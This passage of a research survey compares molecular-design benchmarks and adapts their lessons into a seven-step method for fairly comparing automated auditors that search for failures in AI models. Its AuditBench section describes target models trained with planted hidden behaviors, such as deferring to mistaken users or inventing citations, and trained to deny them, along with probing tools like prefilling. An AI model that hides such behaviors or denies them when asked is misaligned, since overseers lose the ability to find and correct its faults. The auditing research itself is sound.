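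### What the 25 methods achieved

Within a few hundred calls, no method could solve any but the easiest tasks. These are the five highest totals at 10,000 calls, with scores on three of the tasks:

| Method | Type | Total, 23 tasks | Activity against the protein JNK3 | Matching a formula (C₉H₁₀N₂O₂PF₂Cl) | Sitagliptin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | Reinforcement learning | 14.20 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
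| Graph GA | Genetic algorithm | 13.75 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| SELFIES-REINVENT | Reinforcement learning | 13.47 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| GP BO | Bayesian optimization | 13.16 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| STONED | Genetic algorithm | 13.02 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

REINVENT and Graph GA were already several years old, and papers on newer methods rarely included them as baselines. Gao and colleagues concluded that the lack of a standard benchmark had hidden how little the newer methods improved on the two older ones.

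REINVENT's lead of 0.45 over Graph GA is fragile because about 40% of it comes from one lucky run on a task based on the drug valsartan. Molecules in this task score zero unless they contain a particular substructure. REINVENT averaged 0.178 with a standard deviation of 0.358, which is what one successful run and four failures would give, while the other nine methods in the top ten scored zero. *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory* (2026) leaves this task out of its averages for a similar reason, and also counts the tasks on which one method beats another.

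A method's family was a poor guide to its performance. The best and worst methods both used reinforcement learning. The worst, MolDQN, builds molecules atom by atom. Six of the 25 methods did worse than picking molecules at random from the database.

The ranking also depended on the task. Genetic algorithms that edit text did especially well on four tasks in which the score depends on matching a chemical formula. SMILES GA, one of these algorithms, beat REINVENT 0.86 to 0.64 on the formula task in the table but lost 0.32 to 0.78 on JNK3. A benchmark with enough formula tasks would have ranked a different method first.

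GP BO, which uses a surrogate model, beat Graph GA on 12 of the 23 tasks but had a lower total because of the same four formula tasks. It scored 0.80 points lower than Graph GA across those four and 0.21 higher across the other nineteen. Gao and colleagues think the main limit on GP BO was the accuracy of its predictions. Using a surrogate model to choose molecules from a database was clearly better than choosing them at random, but adding one to another method, GFlowNet, made it worse on almost every task.

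The ranking also depended on the measure. A neural network trained on its own best molecules, the type that had nearly matched Graph GA on GuacaMol, came second when methods were ranked by their best single molecule after 10,000 calls. It fell to sixth under PMO's score because it needed more calls to reach that result.

The default settings from a method's original paper were never the best ones. For example, the best value for the REINVENT setting that controls how strongly the oracle's score influences training was much higher than its developers had suggested. They had not designed REINVENT for a limit of 10,000 calls. Running a rival method with its published settings can therefore make it look worse than it is.

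### A genetic algorithm as the minimum standard

Even after this retuning, PMO's genetic algorithms produced about 100 molecules per generation, which left only about 100 generations within the query limit. In *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation*, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2023) tested a version called MOL_GA with five molecules per generation, which allows about 2,000 generations. It scored 14.71, higher than all 25 methods in the original benchmark.

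MOL_GA uses the same mutations and crossovers as Graph GA but has its own rule for choosing parents, so the smaller generations may not account for the whole gain of 0.96. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato attribute the result mainly to how Gao and colleagues had tuned the baselines, and they don't think MOL_GA is an especially good method.

The result also depends on the mix of tasks. MOL_GA's total is 0.51 higher than REINVENT's, but it scored 0.97 higher on the four formula tasks combined and 0.46 lower on the rest.

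In a second experiment, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato looked at a popular test in which a model generates 10,000 molecules that should be chemically valid, different from one another and absent from a reference database. Ten neural models scored between 95% and 100% on each measure. A trick from Renz and colleagues (2019) that adds one carbon atom to a known molecule scored above 99.8% on all three, which suggests that the test is a poor measure of a model's usefulness.

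Tripp and Hernández-Lobato therefore propose the *GA criterion*, a rule that a new method should have some advantage over genetic algorithms. The advantage can be better results, or a good reason to expect the method to overcome a limitation of randomly changing known molecules. They want peer reviewers to enforce the rule because researchers usually hope their own method will perform best, so they have little reason to carefully tune the methods they compare it with.

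The rule is harder to pass against some genetic algorithms than others. REINVENT would pass against Graph GA but fail against MOL_GA. MOL_GA itself may not be the best that a genetic algorithm can do with 10,000 calls.

### Molecules that exploit the oracle

Searches in chemistry exploit an oracle's mistakes just as attackers exploit a judge's. A standard target in early papers was penalized logP, which estimates how much better a molecule dissolves in oil than in water and subtracts penalties for awkward structures. Ahn and colleagues raised the record score from 27.22 to 31.40 by producing unrealistic molecules with long chains of sulfur atoms. Other teams had found similar molecules with reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and a search over embeddings, so the problem was clearly the oracle rather than any one search method. Gao and colleagues left logP out of PMO, noting that adding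 carbon atoms is enough to raise it.

GuacaMol's scores have a milder version of this problem. Brown and colleagues checked each method's best molecules against rules that chemists use to screen out unstable or otherwise unsuitable compounds. About 77% of the neural network's molecules passed, the same share as the best molecules in the database, but only 40% of Graph GA's did.

Ahn and colleagues later scored both methods using only molecules that passed such a filter. Across the 20 tasks, the scores sum to 17.25 for the neural network and 16.56 for Graph GA, which reverses their order in the original benchmark. Some of the change may come from rerunning the methods, since the neural network's score rose on several tasks.

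The filter also makes mistakes. The leading methods all rediscovered the drug troglitazone and scored a perfect 1.0 without the filter, but none scored above 0.84 with it, so the filter apparently rejects troglitazone.

More realistic oracles can also be wrong. *Beyond Drug Discovery* (Blaschke, Kienzle and colleagues, 2026) introduced NMO, a benchmark that scores molecules for nanotechnology with quantum simulations. On a task about detecting terahertz radiation, the fast simulation used in the search gave some molecules scores of 26 to 29, while a slower, more accurate one gave them 5 to 12. The search still made real discoveries. When the researchers rechecked 180 of the highest-scoring molecules with the slower simulation, 78 beat the best previously published candidate.

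### Counting different hits

PMO's score doesn't require the ten best molecules to differ much from one another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine diversity thoroughly.

The average score of all the molecules a method generates can be even more misleading. In *Molecular Design in Synthetically Accessible Chemical Space via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), MolDQN's molecules had an average predicted activity of 0.82 against the protein DRD2, compared with 0.43 for a simpler method, hill climbing. But only 12% of MolDQN's output was unique, and it found about 10 active molecules, while hill climbing found 43.

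Average distance between molecules, a common measure of diversity, can stay high despite this kind of repetition. *Beyond Affinity* (2026) reports diversity scores between 0.88 and 0.93 for eleven methods, even though the share of unique molecules ranged from 9% to 100%. Suppose a method generates nine very different molecules, eleven times each. About a tenth of the pairs are then identical, so the average distance is only about a tenth lower than for 99 equally different molecules.

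Some benchmarks count groups of similar hits instead. *From Tokens to Blocks* (2026) searches for molecules that bind to five proteins and counts a molecule as a hit only if it is new and meets several requirements. It then reports #Circles, the number of structurally distinct clusters among those hits.

One way to make such a count is to look for the largest set of hits in which every pair is at least a fixed distance apart. Intermediate hits then can't merge two very different ones, which avoids the chaining problem Shelar and Desell had when they grouped prompts. The result still depends on the chosen distance and on whether it reflects differences that matter to a chemist.

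Speed and diversity can also conflict. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), a method called EvoDiverse reached better scores sooner than MOLLEO, an evolutionary method that uses a language model, but produced slightly less diverse molecules.

### What pretraining contributes

GenMol and f-RAG, two of the strongest recent methods on PMO, assemble molecules from fragments and train on large collections of drug-like molecules before the search. Blaschke and colleagues tested them and three older or simpler methods on NMO, where molecules have to attach to gold surfaces. Each run had 10,000 calls. The table gives the area under the curve of the ten best molecules' average score, which can exceed 1 on these tasks.

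| Method | Turning heat into electricity | Blocking heat | Detecting terahertz radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-RAG | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| GenMol | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| REINVENT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MOL_GA | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Genetic GFN | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

MOL_GA, which has no pretraining, beat both PMO leaders on every task. Genetic GFN, which combines a trained generator with genetic operators, did best overall. Blaschke and colleagues conclude that recent progress on drug benchmarks comes mostly from task-specific knowledge rather than better search.

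This probably overstates the case. None of the five methods can choose where a molecule attaches to the gold, so the researchers fixed the attachment points by a simple rule, which may have suited some methods better than others. Pretraining on drug-like molecules also helped on one task. When the researchers pretrained Genetic GFN on random artificial molecules instead, its score for detecting radiation fell from 1.29 to 0.62, while its scores on the other two tasks rose slightly.

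A more specific objection is that GenMol and f-RAG use a separate set of fragments and separate settings for each PMO task. *GenMol* (2025) reports that a version with only ten fragments scored 0.62 instead of 0.83 on rediscovering celecoxib. Blaschke and colleagues also object to methods that get a better starting point by calling the oracle before the official count begins. NMO bans both these early calls and tuning for individual tasks, and it requires one configuration for all three tasks.

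### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Scores on PMO have risen since 2022, when REINVENT led the original benchmark with a total of 14.2. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares a new method with GenMol, f-RAG, Genetic GFN and others, lists totals between 15.0 and 17.5 at 10,000 calls.

Many researchers now use much smaller query limits, closer to the number of experiments a laboratory could afford. *MolLIBRA* (2026) allows 1,000 calls per task. *SEISMO* (2026), which uses a language model to propose molecules, allows 50 and measures how many calls older methods need to reach the same quality.

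MOLLEO is an early example of a method that keeps the population of a genetic algorithm but has a general language model write the new molecules. *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method, which prompts the model with a few molecules from the population and has it write one that resembles them. This step replaces both mutation and crossover.

Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, compared 34 methods on PMO with only 210 calls. Their own approach was to give Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ten random molecules with their scores and let it propose 20 batches of ten, reading the results after each batch. ExLLM also uses a language model but adds more machinery around it. These are PMO scores for four of the tasks:

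| Method | Similarity to albuterol | Rediscovering celecoxib | Activity against DRD2 | Matching a formula (C₇H₈N₂O₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| ExLLM | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GenMol | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| MOLLEO | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GP BO | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Graph GA | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

GenMol had the highest score on 13 of the 23 tasks. ExLLM had the highest average score for its ten best molecules after 210 calls, at 0.738, followed by Opus 5 at 0.596 and GenMol at 0.590. On four selected tasks, the other specialist methods needed at least three times as many calls as Opus 5 to match it, and many needed 20 to 40 times as many. These figures exclude runs that never matched Opus 5, so they probably understate the difference.

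GenMol's 0.92 on DRD2 is surprisingly high, because its ten best molecules could average that over 210 calls only if they were close to perfect almost from the start. General training on drug-like molecules wouldn't reveal which protein the oracle is for, so the score suggests that GenMol began with information about the task, as Blaschke and colleagues argue.

Hu and colleagues also write that Opus 5 achieves 64% of GP-MoLFormer-SIM's performance with 2.1% of the calls. This compares scores at different budgets, which puts Opus 5 at a disadvantage. If Opus 5 kept its final average for the remaining 9,790 calls, as SEGO does, its total would be about 13.6, or 89% of GP-MoLFormer-SIM's 15.2. That is almost as high as the 13.75 that Graph GA scored with 10,000 calls in the original benchmark.

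Opus 5 did much better when it kept a record of its reasoning. Its average after 210 calls was 0.596 with the record and 0.464 when it saw only the earlier molecules and scores.

Some of the advantage of language models may come from extra information. MolLIBRA, for example, gives its language model a description of each task, while a genetic algorithm receives only scores. A language model may also recognize the benchmark. Hu and colleagues tested this by shifting and distorting standard mathematical functions so that their best points moved. Opus 5 found the exact optimum of some of the original functions but did worse on the altered versions. Its written reasoning also showed that it sometimes recognized which function it was optimizing.

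The molecular tasks have been public since 2018 and were not disguised. On the valsartan task, REINVENT seems to have succeeded in one of five runs of 10,000 calls each. Opus 5 averaged 0.89 after 210 calls, which is possible only if all five of its runs succeeded. It may have inferred the required substructure from its knowledge of chemistry or memorized the task.

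## Running and reporting a fair comparison of automated auditors

An automated auditor is a system that searches for a model's failures with little or no human steering. Suppose a team has built an auditor that uses a language model to read its past attempts, and the team wants to know whether this auditor finds more failures per query than simpler methods. The team could find out by following the seven steps below, which are adapted from molecular design to account for differences between AI models and the programs that score molecules.

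### Step 1: choose several kinds of failure

Gao and colleagues recommend testing general-purpose methods on several types of oracle. This advice also applies to automated auditors, because kinds of failure differ at least as much as chemical tasks do. Making a model abandon a correct answer takes persuasive wording, while making it invent a citation may take an obscure topic, so a method could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

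A total over all behaviors can mostly reflect the results for one of them. Renz, Luukkonen and Klambauer (2024), in *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design*, counted structurally different hits for three proteins. Every method found roughly ten times as many for one protein as for the other two, so a sum of the raw counts would mostly reflect the results for that protein. To avoid this, a team comparing auditors can divide each count by the highest count that any method reached on the same behavior, and also publish the results for each behavior.

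Counting failures also doesn't show how many the search missed. In *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design*, Thomas, Bou and De Fabritiis (2025) make this objection to counts of diverse hits. Each task in their benchmark, MolExp, has two to four known drug candidates as hidden targets, and the score is the product of the search's best similarity to each target. A search that matches one of three targets perfectly but reaches only 0.4 on the others scores 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while one that reaches 0.6 on all three scores 0.22. In the runs they plot, no method found every target within 10,000 calls. An auditor can get a similar list of known targets by planting failures in a model, as AuditBench did.

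### Step 2: fix the budget and the score

The chemists' rule of equal oracle calls applies directly here, as long as the team states what counts as a query. The team also has to choose which resource to hold equal. When Renz and colleagues compared methods, AugMemory came first with a limit of 10,000 calls, but LSTM-HC, a simpler method that needs less computing per molecule, came first with a limit of 600 seconds. In the example here, every method gets 2,000 target queries per run, including repeats and every turn of a conversation, and the team records tokens and judge calls separately.

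PMO's score averages the ten best candidates found so far, which works when scores are graded but not when the judge outputs only yes or no. In that case, the average reaches its maximum as soon as the search has ten hits, even if all ten are near-copies. The team should instead count distinct failures, using a rule for merging near-copies that it writes down before the search starts.

A fair comparison should also use failure counts taken at equal numbers of queries. *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery* (2025) varied the number of generated molecules from 100 to a million. A standard measure of their similarity to known molecules stabilized only above 10,000, more than most studies generate. Two methods can therefore look different only because one generated more output.

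Many search methods aim for a single best result, so scoring them on variety puts them at a disadvantage unless their objective also rewards it. Renz and colleagues therefore gave a score of zero to any molecule too similar to an earlier hit, which proved crucial in their early experiments. This filter is harder to use in an audit, where it works better with a graded judge than with a yes-or-no one. Chemical scores are graded, so the search still gets a signal from molecules that are not yet hits. With a yes-or-no judge, the filter turns some of the few successes into zeros, and a GRPO attacker would have even more groups that provide no learning signal.

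### Step 3: include strong simple baselines

The team needs three baselines:

- blind sampling from a fixed pool of inputs;
- best-of-N, using the same language model and instructions as the new auditor but without feedback;
- a well-tuned evolutionary search.

The evolutionary search comes from chemistry, where Tripp and Hernández-Lobato argue that every new method should show some advantage over genetic algorithms. The same rule applies to automated auditors, but it is not enough when the aim is to find varied failures. When Renz and colleagues tested searches for varied molecules, all three genetic algorithms did worse than they had in searches for a single best molecule.

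Blind sampling can be hard to beat. On MolExp, screening known molecules scored 1.36. Three of the seven trained methods scored lower, between 1.21 and 1.33, and the best scored 1.62. Two of those three gaps are small enough to be chance, but the trained methods should have been clearly ahead. Renz and colleagues tested a version of screening that sorts the library so that the first molecules are as different from one another as possible. An auditor could sort a pool of objections the same way without using any queries.

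A best-of-N baseline matters more in auditing than in most of chemistry because it controls for the language model's prior knowledge of failures, so it needs the same list of known techniques as the new auditor.

### Step 4: tune every method on separate tasks

Gao and colleagues advise retuning whenever the tasks or test conditions change, which for auditors includes every new target model. Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings for each method with the same number of queries. Renz and colleagues, for example, tried 15 random settings for each combination of method, protein and type of budget.

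The chemists mostly tuned on the same tasks they used for scoring. Both of PMO's tuning tasks are among its 23 test tasks, and Renz and colleagues tuned on each protein separately. A team comparing auditors should instead tune on behaviors left out of the final test, because someone auditing a new model doesn't yet know its failures and can't tune on them.

With two such behaviors, 15 settings and three methods to tune (blind sampling needs no tuning), this takes

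3 × 15 × 2 × 2,000 = 180,000

target queries. The team should publish the range of settings it tried, because equal effort is little help if the range leaves out the setting that matters. One setting that is easy to forget is how many separate runs share the budget. Thomas and colleagues found that adding independently trained agents kept improving exploration, while training one agent for longer brought diminishing returns.

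### Step 5: run several seeds on the same behaviors

Chemists repeat each search because the search itself is random. Auditors have a further reason, since the target's replies usually vary too. A seed here means one complete, independent run. With 20 behaviors, 4 methods (the new auditor and its three baselines), 5 seeds and 2,000 queries per run, the main test needs

20 × 4 × 5 × 2,000 = 800,000

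target queries, and about as many calls to the judge.

#### What the repeats buy

To see what the team could cut, take the average gap between two methods, measured in distinct failures per run. If both methods face the same B behaviors with S seeds each, the variance of the estimated gap is

σ_D²/B + 2σ_R²/(BS).

σ_D measures how much the true gap varies from one behavior to another, and σ_R how much one method's results vary between runs on the same behavior. Suppose σ_D = 3 and σ_R = 4. The last column shows roughly how large a gap must be to stand out from chance, at two standard errors.

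| Design for 4 methods | Target queries | Standard error | Gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 behaviors, 5 seeds | 800,000 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| 20 behaviors, 2 seeds | 320,000 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| 20 behaviors, 1 seed | 160,000 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 8 behaviors, 5 seeds | 320,000 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 40 behaviors, 2 seeds | 640,000 | 0.79 | 1.6 |

Cutting seeds from five to two saves 60% of the queries and raises the standard error by about a quarter, while cutting behaviors from 20 to 8 saves the same number of queries but raises the standard error by more than half. With 20 behaviors, no number of seeds can bring the standard error below 0.67, because adding seeds doesn't reduce the first term. Forty behaviors with two seeds each would use fewer queries than the original plan and give a more precise estimate, if the team can prepare and check that many behaviors.

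Dropping a method saves 200,000 queries and leaves the remaining comparisons as precise as before, but the team can no longer say that its auditor beats that baseline. Halving each run to 1,000 queries saves 400,000, but the team would miss any method that overtakes the others only later in the run. The early part of a long run usually shows what a shorter run would have found, except when a method plans around its budget. The attacker built by Chen and colleagues is an exception because its comparison reward shrinks as the budget runs out.

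#### Pairing

Testing every method on the same behaviors keeps these standard errors small. Suppose each method instead had its own 20 behaviors, and the average number of failures varied between behaviors with a standard deviation of 6. The standard error of the gap would rise from 0.88 to 1.98, because one method's behaviors might be easier by chance. Getting back to 0.88 would take about 100 behaviors per method, or about four million queries.

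Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the same effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4 points. Wang also found that, in paired comparisons, variation between repeated answers usually exceeds variation between questions, which is why the example above gives the runs a larger spread than the behaviors. Whether auditors follow the same pattern is unknown, so the team should estimate both kinds of variation in a small pilot.

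The calculation has to treat the behavior as the unit, because five seeds on one behavior are not five independent tests. If the team treated all 100 pairs of runs as independent, it would get a standard error of 0.64 instead of 0.88. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. For this reason, the paper resamples whole questions. It also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The team could run its own null test by splitting one method's seeds into two groups and comparing them as if they were different methods. If the test often finds a difference between the groups, something is wrong with the test.

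#### A target that changes

A company can update its model in the middle of an experiment. If a team runs all the baselines in March and the new auditor in May, it might be testing them on different versions of the model. The team should use a fixed version where the company offers one, interleave the methods' runs, and send the same few hundred stored inputs at the start and end of the experiment to check for a change.

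### Step 6: publish whole curves and worst runs

The team should publish each method's full discovery curve, along with the area under it. For distinct failures, the area is easy to calculate by hand. If a run finds its failures at queries q₁, q₂ and so on, and the budget is N, then

score = Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ/N).

Each distinct failure's score is the share of the budget left when the search found it. These scores add up to the number of distinct failures the auditor had found, averaged over the whole run.

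In an invented example, run A finds four new failures, at queries 50, 100, 200 and 400, and run B finds six, at queries 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,200. With a budget of 2,000 queries, A scores 0.975 + 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.63, and B scores 0.7 + 0.65 + 0.6 + 0.55 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.40.

| Budget | Failures, A | Failures, B | Area score, A | Area score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |
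| 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 6 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 6 | 3.75 | 4.27 |

B has more failures from query 1,000 onward, but it doesn't lead on area until the budget passes 2,225. For budgets between those two points, researchers could report either run as the winner by choosing the score. As in chemistry, the area suits someone who may have to stop early, and the final count suits someone who will use the whole budget. Chemists often want the area because they need one or two good molecules soon, whereas a developer repairing a model usually wants as many distinct failures as possible.

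The merging rule can matter as much as the budget. If the failures B found at 700 and 800 queries count as repeats of the one at 600 under a stricter rule, B ties A at four failures and its area score at 2,000 queries drops to 2.15. Publishing the curves under both a strict and a loose rule would show how much the comparison depends on the rule.

Averages can also hide runs that fail completely. Gao and colleagues suggest judging methods by their worst case when each oracle call is expensive. This also makes sense for outside auditors, who may be able to run a method only once. Five runs on a single behavior are too few to judge the worst case, because a method that fails one time in ten has only a 41% chance of failing in any of them. With five runs on each of 20 behaviors, the team has 100 runs per method, which would almost certainly reveal the problem. Renz and colleagues drew error bars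 that cover the full range of results, so readers can see the worst run.

### Step 7: check a sample of hits by hand

Chemists can check everything a search produces because their filters for implausible molecules are programs. In an audit, a second judge can't fully replace such filters, so people have to read some of the results.

Human readers should check a sample of the judge's hits separately for each method. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy for each target and each attack method. Suppose the judge flags 200 hits for one auditor and 150 for another, and readers confirm 60% of the first auditor's and 90% of the second's. The real totals are then about 120 and 135, so the ranking reverses. A random sample of 100 hits per method measures each percentage to within about 10 points, enough to detect a difference this large. The readers shouldn't know which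 method produced which hit.

The team should also check at least one hit from every merged group, because false hits inflate a count of distinct failures even more. Sending each confirmed input to the target ten more times would show which failures are reliable and which happened once by chance. Chemists seldom need this last check because their oracles give repeatable results.

### AuditBench: a test with known answers

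In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models with planted behaviors. They implanted each of 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B by two methods, then trained each resulting model in two ways not to admit to the behavior when asked. In one behavior, Defer-To-Users, the model defers to users who are wrong, which closely resembles the running example. Other behaviors include inventing citations on AI safety and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

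One way to implant a behavior is to train the model on 3,000 conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other is to train the model on 40,000 invented documents that describe a fictional model with the behavior, and then have it play that model. To discourage confessions, the researchers either trained the model on corrected replies alone or used KTO, a method that also penalizes the confessing replies and that made the models harder to audit.

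The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and the researchers give it one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeds if a classifier judges any of them correct. Each configuration had 16 runs per target, or 896 in all.

#### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
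|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (needs internal access) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. In the automatic versions of these methods, a second language model writes a varied batch of prompts and the agent reads all the results. Petri, another automated auditor, works through a list of scenarios.

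Tools that produced good evidence didn't always help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". In two thirds of runs, agents given a plain text completion tool never used it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and often pursued mistaken ideas from the summaries. A comparison should therefore test the complete auditor, because a component that performs well alone may not improve the auditor's results.

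AuditBench doesn't settle which tools are most sample-efficient, because it limits what the agent writes but not how many queries reach the target. One call to an automatic tool sends 20 or 100 prompts, so ten large calls send 1,000 prompts, while ten chat messages send ten. Petri ran about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target before the investigation began. Some of the advantage of automatic prompts may come from sending more queries, and a rerun with a cap on target replies would show how much.

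The overall averages also hide large differences between targets. Text completion succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool also depended on the behavior. The agent identified Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and in 17 with ordinary chat. For a behavior in which the model withholds information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with ordinary chat. The Defer-To-Users result is useful to outside auditors because Petri needs only conversations. The three automatic tools need more control over the target's input format than many commercial services allow.

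The rates are also harder to trust because the reported averages seem to include 12 models that the researchers used to develop their tools. Under this scoring, an auditor that had memorized the published list could guess ten of the 14 behaviors without sending a query and be right 71% of the time, better than any tool in the table. Future comparisons need private behaviors and a baseline in which the agent guesses without access to the target.

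#### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, whereas ordinary training may produce behaviors that are more spread out. Models trained on documents about their own behavior may also repeat that material when asked to continue a text, which a model that became sycophantic in ordinary training can't do because it saw no such documents. This would help explain why text completion works so well on models trained with them.

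Planted behaviors can be harder to find in another respect, because these models have learned to deny them. A model that gives in to mistaken users normally does so openly, so the auditor's difficulty is finding wording that triggers the behavior rather than getting the model to admit it. AuditBench scores only whether the auditor identifies a behavior, which is a different task from collecting many inputs that trigger it.

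Planting a fault can introduce others. In an earlier version of AuditBench, an error in the KTO data taught some models to add an invented user message to the end of their replies. This happened in 20% of the transcripts scanned. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. An agent that reported this fault would have found a real failure but received no credit, because the fault wasn't on the list of planted faults.

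Average success on the same 14 behaviors varied from 22% to 51% depending on the training method, so a ranking from one kind of planted failure may not hold for another, let alone for natural ones. But planted behaviors are the only ones for which anyone knows what a search missed. In the 20-behavior design, the team could use ten planted and ten natural behaviors and report them separately. If the methods rank in the same order on both sets, the result is much more likely to hold for a new model.

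### Signs of an unfair comparison

A reader can check most of these in a paper's methods section and appendices:

- The new method gets many attempts per goal and its rivals get one, or the paper doesn't state the number.
- Multiplying the published settings (training steps, attempts per step and number of tasks) gives far more queries than the stated budget.
- The paper has no result for the same language model sampling without feedback.
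- A rival does no better than plain sampling, which suggests poor tuning or a faulty reimplementation.
- The researchers tuned only their own method, or tuned it on the test tasks.
- The rivals' figures come from an earlier paper, which may have used a different judge or an older version of the target.
- The paper gives one average over all behaviors, and a single easy behavior could account for the lead.
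- The error bars treat thousands of queries as independent although the test covers only a handful of behaviors.
- Results appear at one budget only, with no curve to show whether the order changes just before or after it.
- The judge that guided the search also scored it, and nobody checked hits from each method by hand.
- The paper counts "unique" or "diverse" failures without saying when two failures are the same.
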